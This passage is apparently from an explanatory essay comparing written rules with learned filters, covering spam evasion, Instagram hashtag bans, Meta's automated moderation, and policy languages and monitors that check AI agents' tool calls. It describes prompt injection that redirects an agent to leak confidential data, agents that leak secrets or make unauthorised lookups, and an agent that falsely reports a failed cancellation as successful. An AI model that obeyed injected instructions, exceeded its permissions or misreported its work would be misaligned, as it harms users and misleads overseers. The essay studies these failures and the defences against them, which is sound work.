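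Innocent words also count, which is the main advantage over adding up bad signs. A probability of 99.97% means odds of about 3,200 to 1 that the email is spam. Graham wrote programs and had friends who did, so the programming language names "perl" and "python" each had a spam probability of 0.01. Each word divides the odds by 99. Adding "perl" to the email lowers the probability to 97%, and adding "python" as well lowers it to 25%, so the email gets through. Graham's filter missed one spam that was full of programming terms.

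*Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that Graham's filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in his own mail in one month. In total, it had wrongly caught 5 of about 7,740 good emails, or 0.06%, though he didn't trust so small a sample. Two researchers who tried a similar method in 1998 caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham blamed their worse results partly on training the filter on just 160 spams.

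One of Graham's five false positives came from a person in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals. Graham had recently changed the program to distinguish capitals from lowercase letters, and capitals were typical of a well-known scam. A learned filter also generalises from past cases, and its generalisations can be overinclusive. They are harder to spot in advance because nobody has written them down.

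### Adding innocent words

Graham expected spammers to find it hard to beat a filter like his. But once learned filters became common, spammers began padding their emails with innocent words and using spellings like "vi@gra", much as people later altered banned hashtags.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter, which combines word probabilities much as Graham's did, using 2,412 good emails and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 spams when the mail was unaltered. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew the filter's probabilities. It missed all 481 spams when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

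They also built a filter that accounts for such changes. For each email, it checks which spams a clever spammer might have altered to produce it, and counts that possibility as evidence. This filter missed 93 spams with added words and 164 with synonyms, and it blocked at most one good email. However, they assumed that each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has adapted. Over repeated rounds, neither side gained a lasting advantage. Words that spammers added became suspicious, so spammers stopped using them. The words then looked innocent and became useful to spammers again.

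Real spammers know less about the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many words an outsider would need to add to get spam through. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 emails labelled by Hotmail users. The maximum entropy filter, which sets the weights of all the words together to separate spam from good mail, missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test emails the spammer must send first.

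| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess from public texts | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Use the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Search for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

When guessing, the spammer picks words that are common in, say, news reports and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made things worse because so many spammers were already using them. For the other two methods, the spammer needs an account behind the filter to see which test emails arrive. Lowd and Meek point out that sixty thousand tests are little extra work for someone who wants to send ten million emails.

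The more accurate filter was easier to beat for a spammer who could test it. It gave very large weights to a few innocent words, and a spammer who found them needed only nine words to get past it. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to how well either filter would stop someone searching for a way past it, just as average error rates are a poor guide with taxpayers.

Both filters allowed 10% false positives, far more than would be acceptable in practice. Lowd and Meek attribute some of these to users who mislabelled their mail. They also briefly tried a 5% rate, which made the filters even more vulnerable.

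### Retraining, and having something to sell

If spammers can beat both kinds of filter, the case for learning depends on whether retraining restores the filters' performance. Lowd and Meek's attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After they added doctored spams to the training data and retrained the filters, both blocked about as much doctored spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attacks.

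The spammers in this test used the same list of words before and after retraining, so the test doesn't show how the filters would do against a new list. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Developers can update written rules too, and SpamAssassin recalculates the scores of some of its rules every night. The main difference is that when spammers switch to "vi@gra", somebody has to notice and write a pattern for it. A learned filter picks up the new spelling once users have marked enough of these emails as spam. Graham pointed out that such a misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the original word, since honest people rarely use it.

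Retraining depends on a steady supply of correctly labelled examples, which email users provide by pressing a button. People who run agents usually have far fewer examples of harmful actions, and would rather not collect them by letting the harm happen. Attackers can also add examples of their own. Nelson and his co-authors showed experimentally that an attacker who controls 1% of a filter's training messages can make the filter unusable. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, the user marks it as spam, and the filter starts to block ordinary mail.

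Graham also argued that spammers can change their spelling, addresses and software, but they still have to sell something, and a sales pitch reads differently from most people's mail. He predicted that spam would shrink to a line or two of neutral text and a link. Such an email might get past a filter, but few people would respond to it, so it might not be worth sending. One of the four spams his filter missed in that month of testing was of this kind.

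He suggested that every user should have a separately trained filter, so that spammers couldn't test their emails on a copy at home. They could already do this with SpamAssassin. In 2003 a company was offering to run customers' emails through SpamAssassin and tell them whether the filter would block them.

The argument from selling has only partly held up. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), sorted 5.1 million spams by topic and found that the leading topic had shifted from business offers to "account information". Many of these emails posed as notices from social media companies and asked people to confirm a registration or reset a password. A fake notice sells nothing and uses the same words as a real one. But the sender still has to get the reader to click a link or give something away, which gives a filter something to check for.

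### The rules that remain

These experiments are old, and today's learned filters are much better than word counts. But written rules, including SpamAssassin's, are still used alongside them. According to the SpamAssassin project's status page, version 4.0.2 came out in August 2025, and new rules come partly from volunteers and partly from automated processing of sorted mail.

SpamAssassin's score file still lists rules for "refinance now" phrases, free pornography and several disguised spellings of Viagra, but their score of 0 switches them off. The score of a rule about web addresses was cut from as much as 2.8 to 0.1, with a note from 2019 that it was "performing terribly". In 2021 a maintainer withdrew the fixed scores of two rules about mailing software after users reported that the rules were catching real mail. The rule for "Dear friend" still adds more than 2.5 points when every kind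 of test is switched on.

SpamAssassin now gives some of its highest scores to matches on blocklists, which list internet addresses that send spam or should not be sending mail directly. A match on either of two such lists adds 3.335 points, more than any single phrase in the pillow advertisement. Allowlists lower the score, and a commercial certificate for well-behaved senders takes off 5 points. Like the town council's register of memorials, these lists let a program look up a decision someone else made. Blocklists are overinclusive in a different way from content filters. Graham observed that the mail a content filter stops by mistake tends to look like spam, while a blocklist can stop ordinary mail because the sender chose the wrong internet provider.

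The large mail services have also added explicit rules about identity. Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024, and Microsoft's Outlook.com has since 2025. Gmail and Outlook.com apply the full requirements to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day. These senders must publish which servers may send mail for their domain, add a digital signature to each message, and state what should happen to mail that fails these checks. The receiving service can test all of this exactly, without judging the message's content.

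A spammer can pass authentication by registering a new domain and setting it up properly, so passing doesn't show whether anyone wants the email. Authentication does make it much harder to forge mail from a bank's own domain, and it lets blocklists and learned filters reliably link a sender's record to a domain. Rewording the message doesn't erase that record, although a spammer can buy another domain and start again.

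## Social media bans on hashtags and nudity

Spammers alter their wording to reach people who don't want their email, but social media users also do it to help people find posts they want. Instagram users did this after the platform began restricting hashtags in 2012 that promoted eating disorders. Instagram's parent company, Facebook (now Meta), had the opposite problem with its nudity ban when an automated system removed a breast cancer post that the written policy allowed.

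### Hashtags with an extra letter

A hashtag is a word marked with # that links a post to every other post with the same tag. Some people used tags such as #proana ("ana" is short for anorexia) for posts that presented eating disorders as a way of life rather than an illness. In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of Tumblr blogs with such posts, and by May Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to limit this material. Instagram stopped showing results for searches on some of the tags and showed a warning before the results for others.

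Users responded by adding or changing a letter, so #proana became #proanaa. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor et al., 2016), whose title imitates these spellings, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found an average of about 40 altered spellings for each of 17 restricted tags. The spellings became more elaborate over time.

Posts under the altered tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts under the original tags. Self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts also came up more often in them than in posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), a press release from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university.

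The release's full headline adds that banning words "makes it worse", a claim the study supports much less strongly than the headline's first half. The ban was clearly underinclusive, since people kept sharing the same kind of material under tags it didn't cover. But the study can't show what would have happened to these communities without a ban, and Instagram itself was growing quickly in those years.

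The rise in likes and comments could even come from a ban that partly worked. Suppose a tag has 80 casual users, whose posts average 10 likes, and 20 committed users, whose posts average 14. If everyone posts once, the total is 1,080 likes, or 10.8 per post. A ban then drives away the casual users, while the committed ones switch to a new spelling. The average rises about 30%, to 14 likes per post, but the total falls to 280. The remaining posts would probably also be more severe on average, because they come from the most committed users.

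The researchers had another plausible explanation. A search now brought up many similar tags instead of one, so people had more to look at. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the restricted tags with similar ones that Instagram had left unrestricted, or finding out how many people stopped looking.

If Instagram had banned every tag containing "ana", it would have caught #proanaa, but also #banana, #montana and tags naming anyone called Ana. Even that ban would have missed posts with no telltale text. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who had given up hashtags and other textual clues altogether. Their posts were presumably harder for strangers to find, which would be a partial success for the ban.

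Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected a tag links to organisations that offer help. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings, but newcomers would find the material more easily.

### Why Facebook wrote detailed rules

A person who saw #proanaa would probably know at once what it meant, and in its early years Facebook relied on its moderators for this kind of judgement. They had about a page of things to remove and a general instruction to take down anything else that felt wrong. That instruction was a standard, about as loose as the duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

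In November 2009, five years after its launch, Facebook formed a team of about twelve people to specialise in moderation. Dave Willner, an early member, drafted internal rules of roughly 15,000 words. Jud Hoffman, a lawyer, led the effort to turn the draft into a formal system and to publish a less detailed set of Community Standards for users.

Facebook changed its approach because it was growing. It had far more posts to judge, from countries with very different ideas about what is offensive. It also needed many more reviewers, who no longer shared the background of the first few employees. An instruction to remove what feels wrong produces consistent decisions only if the reviewers feel alike. Suppose three in ten reviewers would remove a certain photograph. If two users post it and different reviewers see it, the users will get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Written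 rules can reduce that disagreement, and they are worth the effort for a company that makes the same decision millions of times.

Reviewers had to use distinctions that were quick to apply but only loosely matched the purpose of the rules. For hate speech, Facebook settled on a rule that allowed attacks on institutions, including religions and countries, but not on groups of people. The rule allowed "I hate Islam" but not "I hate Muslims", so anyone who wanted to insult Muslims could easily learn to do it by attacking Islam instead.

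The same rule helped in 2012, when the video *Innocence of Muslims* set off violent protests in several countries. Facebook's team watched it, found no attack on Muslims as people, and left it up. YouTube also kept it online after the Obama administration asked it to review the video again, though it temporarily restricted access in Libya and Egypt. A moderator relying only on a feeling that the video was wrong would have found it much harder to resist that pressure.

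Detailed rules also need exceptions, and companies often learn which ones from complaints. YouTube once removed a video of Egyptian police violence under its guidelines. It restored the video after journalists and protesters explained that Wael Abbas, a human rights activist, had posted it to expose the police.

### The breast cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for Pink October, a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, with captions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Facebook's nudity policy had an exception that covered the post, but a classifier trained to detect nudity removed it. The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its moderation and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

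The Oversight Board's January 2021 decision *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes the purpose of the nudity ban, two written versions of it, and the system that enforced it.

| Stage | Content | Result for this post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Spare people who are sensitive to nudity; keep out images of minors and images shared without consent | Little reason to remove it |
| Facebook's Community Standards | No uncovered female nipples, except in cases such as breast cancer awareness | Allowed |
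| Instagram's Community Guidelines | No nudity, except in cases such as breastfeeding and scars after a mastectomy | Apparently banned |
| Classifier | A prediction, learned from past decisions, of whether an image breaks the policy | Removed |

The exception was therefore missing in two places. Facebook said that its Community Standards also applied on Instagram, so the post was allowed, but Instagram's own guidelines didn't mention breast cancer awareness. The removal notice cited only those guidelines, although they hadn't caused the removal, and this misled the user into thinking that nobody could show a nipple for this purpose.

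The Board wrote that the classifier failed because it had not recognised the words "breast cancer", which were in the image in Portuguese. Meta denies this in its *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, saying its system already took account of text in images. People had been adding "breast cancer" to other nude pictures to get them past the filter, so the company couldn't simply exempt the phrase. The classifier also had few genuine awareness posts to learn from, because they were much rarer than ordinary violations.

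Some invented numbers show how serious this difficulty is. Suppose users post a million nude images that break the policy and 2,000 real images about breast cancer. If only 1% of the violating images include the words "breast cancer", 10,000 violations carry the phrase, and they make up five in six of the nude images that do. A classifier that relied on nudity and the phrase alone would be right to predict a violation, and it would remove all 2,000 real posts. Like the ice-cream seller's brass plate, the phrase may not be sincere, and a program has to look at the rest of the image to find out. A person could have told within seconds from the captions and the close-up symptoms.

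The policy already included an exception for breast cancer awareness, so this case is weaker evidence against written rules than it first seems. The mistake came from a trained model that had learned the common part of the policy much better than the rare exception. An explicit program that removed images with visible nipples unless it found the words "breast cancer" would have kept this post, but it would also have kept all 10,000 of the insincere ones.

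Facebook did not know about the error until the Board selected the case. It then restored the post in early December, more than a month after Pink October had ended. It asked the Board to drop the case or, failing that, to consider only the outcome and not whether a machine or a person had made the decision. The Board refused both requests. It accepted that moderation on this scale needs automation, but held that automation without safeguards was a disproportionate way to police adult nudity.

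The company then added breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines. In July 2021 it began using text to better detect breast cancer context, which suggests that the Board's diagnosis was at least partly right. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in 30 days of early 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Reviewers presumably still removed some of them.

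The errors continued in 2023, when Meta removed an animated video from Facebook for nudity. The video showed how to examine one's breasts for lumps. A user in Spain had posted it in 2014, and fewer than 500 people had seen it. The policy covers "imagery of real nude adults", so an animated breast arguably didn't need the exception. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* notes that Meta restored the video after the Board asked about it.

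### Automated enforcement since January 2025

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes a January 2025 announcement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about changes to the company's filters. The filters had scanned for violations of any policy, but would now focus on illegal content and serious violations. Meta would wait for somebody to report a post before acting on lesser violations. The filters would need "much higher confidence" before they removed anything.

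A higher threshold should produce fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations. The drop in wrongful removals was large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction since the start of the effort at more than 75%. The rise in missed violations was smaller. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its attempts to make fewer mistakes.

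SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, objected that Meta was making fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. A filter that removes fewer posts can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate. If it is wrong in 10% of its removals, it makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 removals and 500 in 5,000.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, doesn't have this problem, and Meta began publishing it at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). So the share of Instagram's removals that were wrong fell from nearly 13% to about 8% in three quarters, while Facebook's hardly changed.

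Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million.

Precision doesn't measure the violations a filter misses. To track these, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks its rules. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Part of the drop may come from a change in measurement, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that later reports would reflect the use of AI to help estimate prevalence. A few months earlier, the same figure for Instagram had risen because Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

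Language models have since taken over much of the reviewing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published in March, says that Meta will change only how it enforces the Community Standards, and that people will still write the policies and handle the hardest decisions. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported on the same day that Meta would use fewer contract moderators. By June language models were handling about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026).

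The new models seem to be better than what they replaced. In early tests on sexual solicitation, Meta found that they caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Wallace reports smaller gains overall, with 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and 10% more violations caught. Meta published these figures as comparisons, so they don't show the actual error rate. A 60% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%.

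Averages also don't show when the errors happen. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes in the middle of a national day of action. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting and sharing. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. The correction was quick by most measures, but the account, like the breast cancer post, was unavailable when its owners most needed it.

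### Code words and language models

Meta says its newer systems can follow slang, emoji and code words that change quickly. Outside researchers have begun to measure how well language models do this. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways. They did this at five levels, replacing more words at each, to make 700 messages. GPT-4o mini still flagged over 80% of the most heavily altered messages when the disguise was one kind of misspelling, but it missed most of the messages that used several code words.

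The extra letter that got past Instagram's search ban would therefore work much less well against even a fairly weak language model. An unrelated word that a group has agreed on is harder for the model to catch, but also harder for readers to understand. When Fillies and colleagues asked the model to restore the original wording, a single code word cut its success rate to 40%. They argue that every disguise has a point beyond which it hides the message from most of the intended audience. The experiment used language models in place of human readers, so it can't show where that point lies for people. A community that has shared a code for years will understand far more of it than a stranger does.

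The trade-off still helps moderators, because someone who wants to spread a false story to millions can't use a code that only a few hundred people know. It helps much less against small groups that only want to talk to each other, like many of the people who used the altered hashtags.

Quick feedback helps people find a spelling that gets past a filter. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes an online game whose chat filter replaces forbidden words with # signs. Some players saw the signs and sent the word again with a different spelling. Instagram users could test a hashtag just as easily by searching for it.

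### Reading a rule and contesting a decision

Keeping a ban's wording secret protects it less than one might expect, because people can find its edges by trial and error. Publishing the rule gives people a text to check decisions against. The Oversight Board overturned the removal of the breast cancer post by comparing the post with a sentence in Facebook's own Community Standards, so Facebook had to agree. If Facebook had had only a classifier, the user could have called the removal unfair but would have had no text to show that it was a mistake.

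The Board relied on a principle from human rights law that restrictions on expression must be "clear, precise, and publicly accessible". Facebook's rules failed this test because the two published versions disagreed and Facebook had not told users which one applied. Facebook could fix the rules by adding a few words, but teaching the classifier the same exception took months of work and a supply of examples, and the classifier still made errors.

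A readable rule is of little use to someone who can't get a decision reviewed. The Oversight Board had asked Meta to tell users which rule they had broken and whether a machine had made the decision, and to let them appeal automated nudity decisions to a person. According to the Board's records, Meta declined to offer these human appeals after studying whether they were feasible. Meta argued that it usually automates removals only when the system is at least as accurate as its reviewers. That argument is reasonable for first decisions but weaker for appeals, because a second system trained on the same decisions may well repeat the first one's mistake.

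The problem is worse when Meta closes a whole account. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board has "due process concerns" about these bans. Meta said in March 2026 that people make the final decision on appeals. Four months later, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI.

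Meta can provide quick human review when it has to. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, the electoral court ordered it to treat both candidates equally. Wallace reports that Meta responded with a list of measures, including human review within two hours whenever its systems automatically restricted either campaign's advertising accounts. Two campaigns need very few reviewers. Offering the same review to every user would cost far more and reduce the savings that led Meta to automate reviews.

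## Policy languages that check an agent's tool calls

A tool call reaches a rule check as a named operation with labelled arguments, so the check doesn't have to infer that the agent is trying to cancel a certain reservation or email a certain address. A filter that receives a breast cancer post as an image, by contrast, must first identify what the image shows. Written rules should therefore work better on tool calls than on images. Several research groups have designed policy languages for tool calls, which are small formal languages for writing rules that a program enforces on an agent.

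### A rule about pouring

In AgentSpec, the language that Wang and colleagues designed, a rule has three working parts. The trigger is an event, usually an action the agent is about to take. The check is a set of conditions, and the rule applies only if all of them hold. The enforcement step is what happens then. One of the rules keeps a household robot from pouring liquid where it would do damage:

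```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `is_into_wettable_object` is a short program that checks whether the target is on a list of things that can safely get wet.

Suppose the robot is about to pour a mug of water on a houseplant. Pouring triggers the rule, but houseplants are on the list, so the condition fails and the robot carries on. If the robot is about to pour water on a laptop, which isn't on the list, the condition holds and the rule ends the task.

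An electric kettle is harder, because water belongs inside it but not on its base. The robot can't make tea if the list leaves out kettles, but it may pour water over the base if the list includes them. The rule's author could replace `stop` with `user_inspection`, so that a person decides, but then the robot would ask about laptops too. To refer only kettles to a person, the author needs another rule with its own list. AgentSpec can also enforce a rule by running a replacement action chosen in advance, or by telling the agent's model about the violation and having it plan again.

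The rule tests only the target, so it would let the robot pour bleach on the houseplant.

### Results in three domains

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving system. They used rules written by people and then rules written by OpenAI's language model o1.

| Domain | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Caught 87.26% of risky programs |
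| Household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Self-driving system | Prevented violations in 8 of 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 79% of those programs, although the paper's headline figure is over 90%. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent's 58 programs didn't contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the share is 91%. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless. All 24 flagged programs in the category for unsafe unpacking of stored data were harmless. The test included no ordinary coding work, so it can't show how often the rules would interrupt a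 programmer.

Without rules, the robot carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The pouring rule alone covered 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. But people had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the result is little evidence of how the rules would handle a hazard that nobody had described.

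Wang and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels for precision and recall in their robot results for o1's rules. They report a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed 29% of the hazardous cases, but they also report that the rules stopped 95.56% of those cases. The test set had 225 hazardous cases, and stopping 215 of them would give a recall of 95.56%. If the rules also blocked 88 safe tasks, they made 303 blocks in all, and 70.96% would be their precision, the share of blocks that stopped a real hazard. In that case, o1's rules missed few hazards, but nearly three in ten of their blocks were needless.

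### What the model-written rules missed

The paper describes only a few failures, but in most of the misses, the rule tested a narrower condition than the one that made the action dangerous.

Given examples of an agent deleting critical configuration files, o1 wrote a rule that listed those files but missed similar ones in the same system folder. A rule about putting down lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle. A rule against heating unsuitable objects on the stove allowed a kettle full of wine, presumably because a kettle is normally fine on a stove. The car was supposed to stay below 30 kilometres per hour in fog or rain, but o1's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. The other two driving failures involved traffic lights, and the paper reports only that the rule didn't specify the right behaviour.

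The needless blocks came from conditions that were too broad. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even onto houseplants. Its rule for preventing collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements, which would probably have saved the houseplant. They would have helped less with the wine, because whoever wrote the requirement would have had to think of a kettle with wine in it. The tests are from early 2025, and a current model would surely write better rules, but it would still choose the conditions in advance from the cases it could come up with.

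### Tracking where information came from

Some actions are dangerous only because of what happened before them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a supplier and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The agent obeys, opens a confidential file and prepares an email. Sending an email is not dangerous in itself, and the text may not look confidential.

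AgentSpec's conditions can consult the agent's earlier steps, but only as a sequence, which doesn't record which steps influenced which. PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, adds that record. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe its current version, which they have renamed FORGE. It builds a graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Before the agent acts, the program follows the arrows back from the proposed action. A simplified version of the rule for the supplier's document is

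deny(a) ← external_send(a) and tainted(a) and has_secret(a)

The supplier's document is untrusted, so it and everything that depends on it count as tainted. Likewise, the confidential file and everything that depends on it count as secret. The email depends on both the document and the file, so the program blocks it. The program would allow an email that depended on only one of them.

Nobody can easily tell which parts of a long conversation a language model used when it wrote a message, so FORGE assumes that it used all of them. As a result, once an agent has read both documents, the rule also blocks unrelated external emails, such as one about lunch.

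Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can redirect an agent from its task. The agent used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and in every row of the table the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
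| A language model picks the permitted tools from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Checks on where each argument came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The policy in the last row lets an agent send an email after reading untrusted text if the address came from the user's request or from a list kept by the operator. Allowing this nearly doubled the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish, with almost no loss of security. It is debatable whether the policy is better than the much simpler choice of tools in the second row. The policy cut successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed 11 percentage points fewer tasks, which is a good trade for a bank but perhaps not for someone planning a holiday.

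In smaller tests, FORGE improved compliance with almost no downside. An agent given only a written instruction not to leak data sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials, but it never did so with FORGE. A group of agents researching drug side effects looked up restricted records 40 times without permission in 15 trials. With FORGE they made no unauthorised lookups and still reached the right answer in every trial. Uchibeke cites results for the first version of PCAS, which raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93% and allowed no violations in monitored runs.

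Like the machine-checked proof in *LEANGUARD*, FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy is right. It also holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it receives are accurate. Some of those facts are less reliable than the logic that uses them. In one demonstration, a manager's assistant asks a personal assistant whether Alex is free this week, and a rule blocks any answer that reveals why he isn't. The first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. After the rule blocked it, the assistant wrote only that Alex was unavailable from Tuesday through Wednesday and on Thursday evening. A language model decided whether each draft gave a reason, a step the researchers call inherently probabilistic.

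### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a program can only watch another program run and stop it before a forbidden step, the only policies it can enforce are safety properties. A run that breaks such a policy does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the breach.

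"Send no email outside the company after reading the payroll file" is a policy of this kind. The monitor has to record only whether the agent has opened the file. If the agent has opened it, the monitor blocks the next outside email. Basin (2012) gives access rules that depend on past actions as a typical example of what such a monitor can enforce.

A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce the policy "Answer every customer eventually." However long a customer has waited, the agent could still answer tomorrow, so it never reaches a point where it has broken the policy. A deadline would create such a point, but stopping the agent then wouldn't produce an answer. Ray notes that later researchers enlarged the class of enforceable policies by letting the monitor hold back actions and reinsert them. AgentSpec's replacement actions are a similar extension, since a rule could send the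 customer a short reply when the agent tries to finish without one.

Policies about secrets have a different limit. Suppose the payroll policy is that outside emails must not reveal anything about salaries. An agent reads the payroll file and writes to a friend outside the company, "Lunch at twelve." If it would have written "Lunch at one" had the director earned less, the email reveals something about the director's salary. Inspecting this run alone can't show that, because it requires a comparison with a run that never happened. The October 2026 paper *Local Allow, Global Deny* argues that current safeguards for agents are monitors in Schneider's sense and so can't enforce a purpose that depends on comparing runs.

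A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that it can check. Banning all outside email after the agent reads the payroll file stops the coded message about lunch, along with every innocent email. FORGE takes the same approach by assuming that an agent used everything it read. These rules are deliberately overinclusive, which is why the agent could finish only a third of its tasks under the strictest policy on AgentDojo.

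The importance of Schneider's limit depends on what people want from their agents. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for coding agents. Of these, 83% concerned actions or file contents that a program can observe, and the other 17% were purely about reasoning, communication or style. Only 26.4% of the observable policies named every command, path or pattern that a program would need, so a program could enforce roughly 300 of the 1,361 as written.

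The policy "Run the full test suite before committing" is well within Schneider's class, since a monitor only has to record whether the tests have passed. But the policy doesn't say which command runs the full suite in a given project, so someone has to specify it and update it when the project changes. Zheng and colleagues let the agent fill in such details, because it has already read the project's files. Their system prevents the agent's rules from weakening any that a person or another program loaded before the agent started.

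### Checking a booking against the database

An airline reservation leaves far fewer details to fill in, because the database already records the fare, the time of booking and whether the passenger has flown. A July 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues tested rule checks at a simulated airline help desk. It is the most favourable evidence for written rules, because the rules could use those records.

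The airline's policy forbids many cancellations, but the cancellation tool only checks that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. If the agent overlooks the policy, it gets no error message and may tell the customer that everything went well. In 78% of the failures in the tests with GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported a problem.

The researchers put four checks, which they call gates, between the agent and the database. Before a cancellation, for instance, a gate looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and any flights already taken, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates never change the database or call a model. If a gate crashes, the agent's call goes ahead.

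With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and 15 fresh trials of each task showed a similar rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. In the original trials, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five of its original attempts, compared with 8% without the gates.

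Stronger models can benefit from the gates too. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though with only five trials per task the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. Palumbo and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark's airline tasks with their own rules and found a similar rise, from 63.0% to 77.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, probably by chance, since the rules blocked it on only two of the 50 tasks.

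In two other settings the gates added little:

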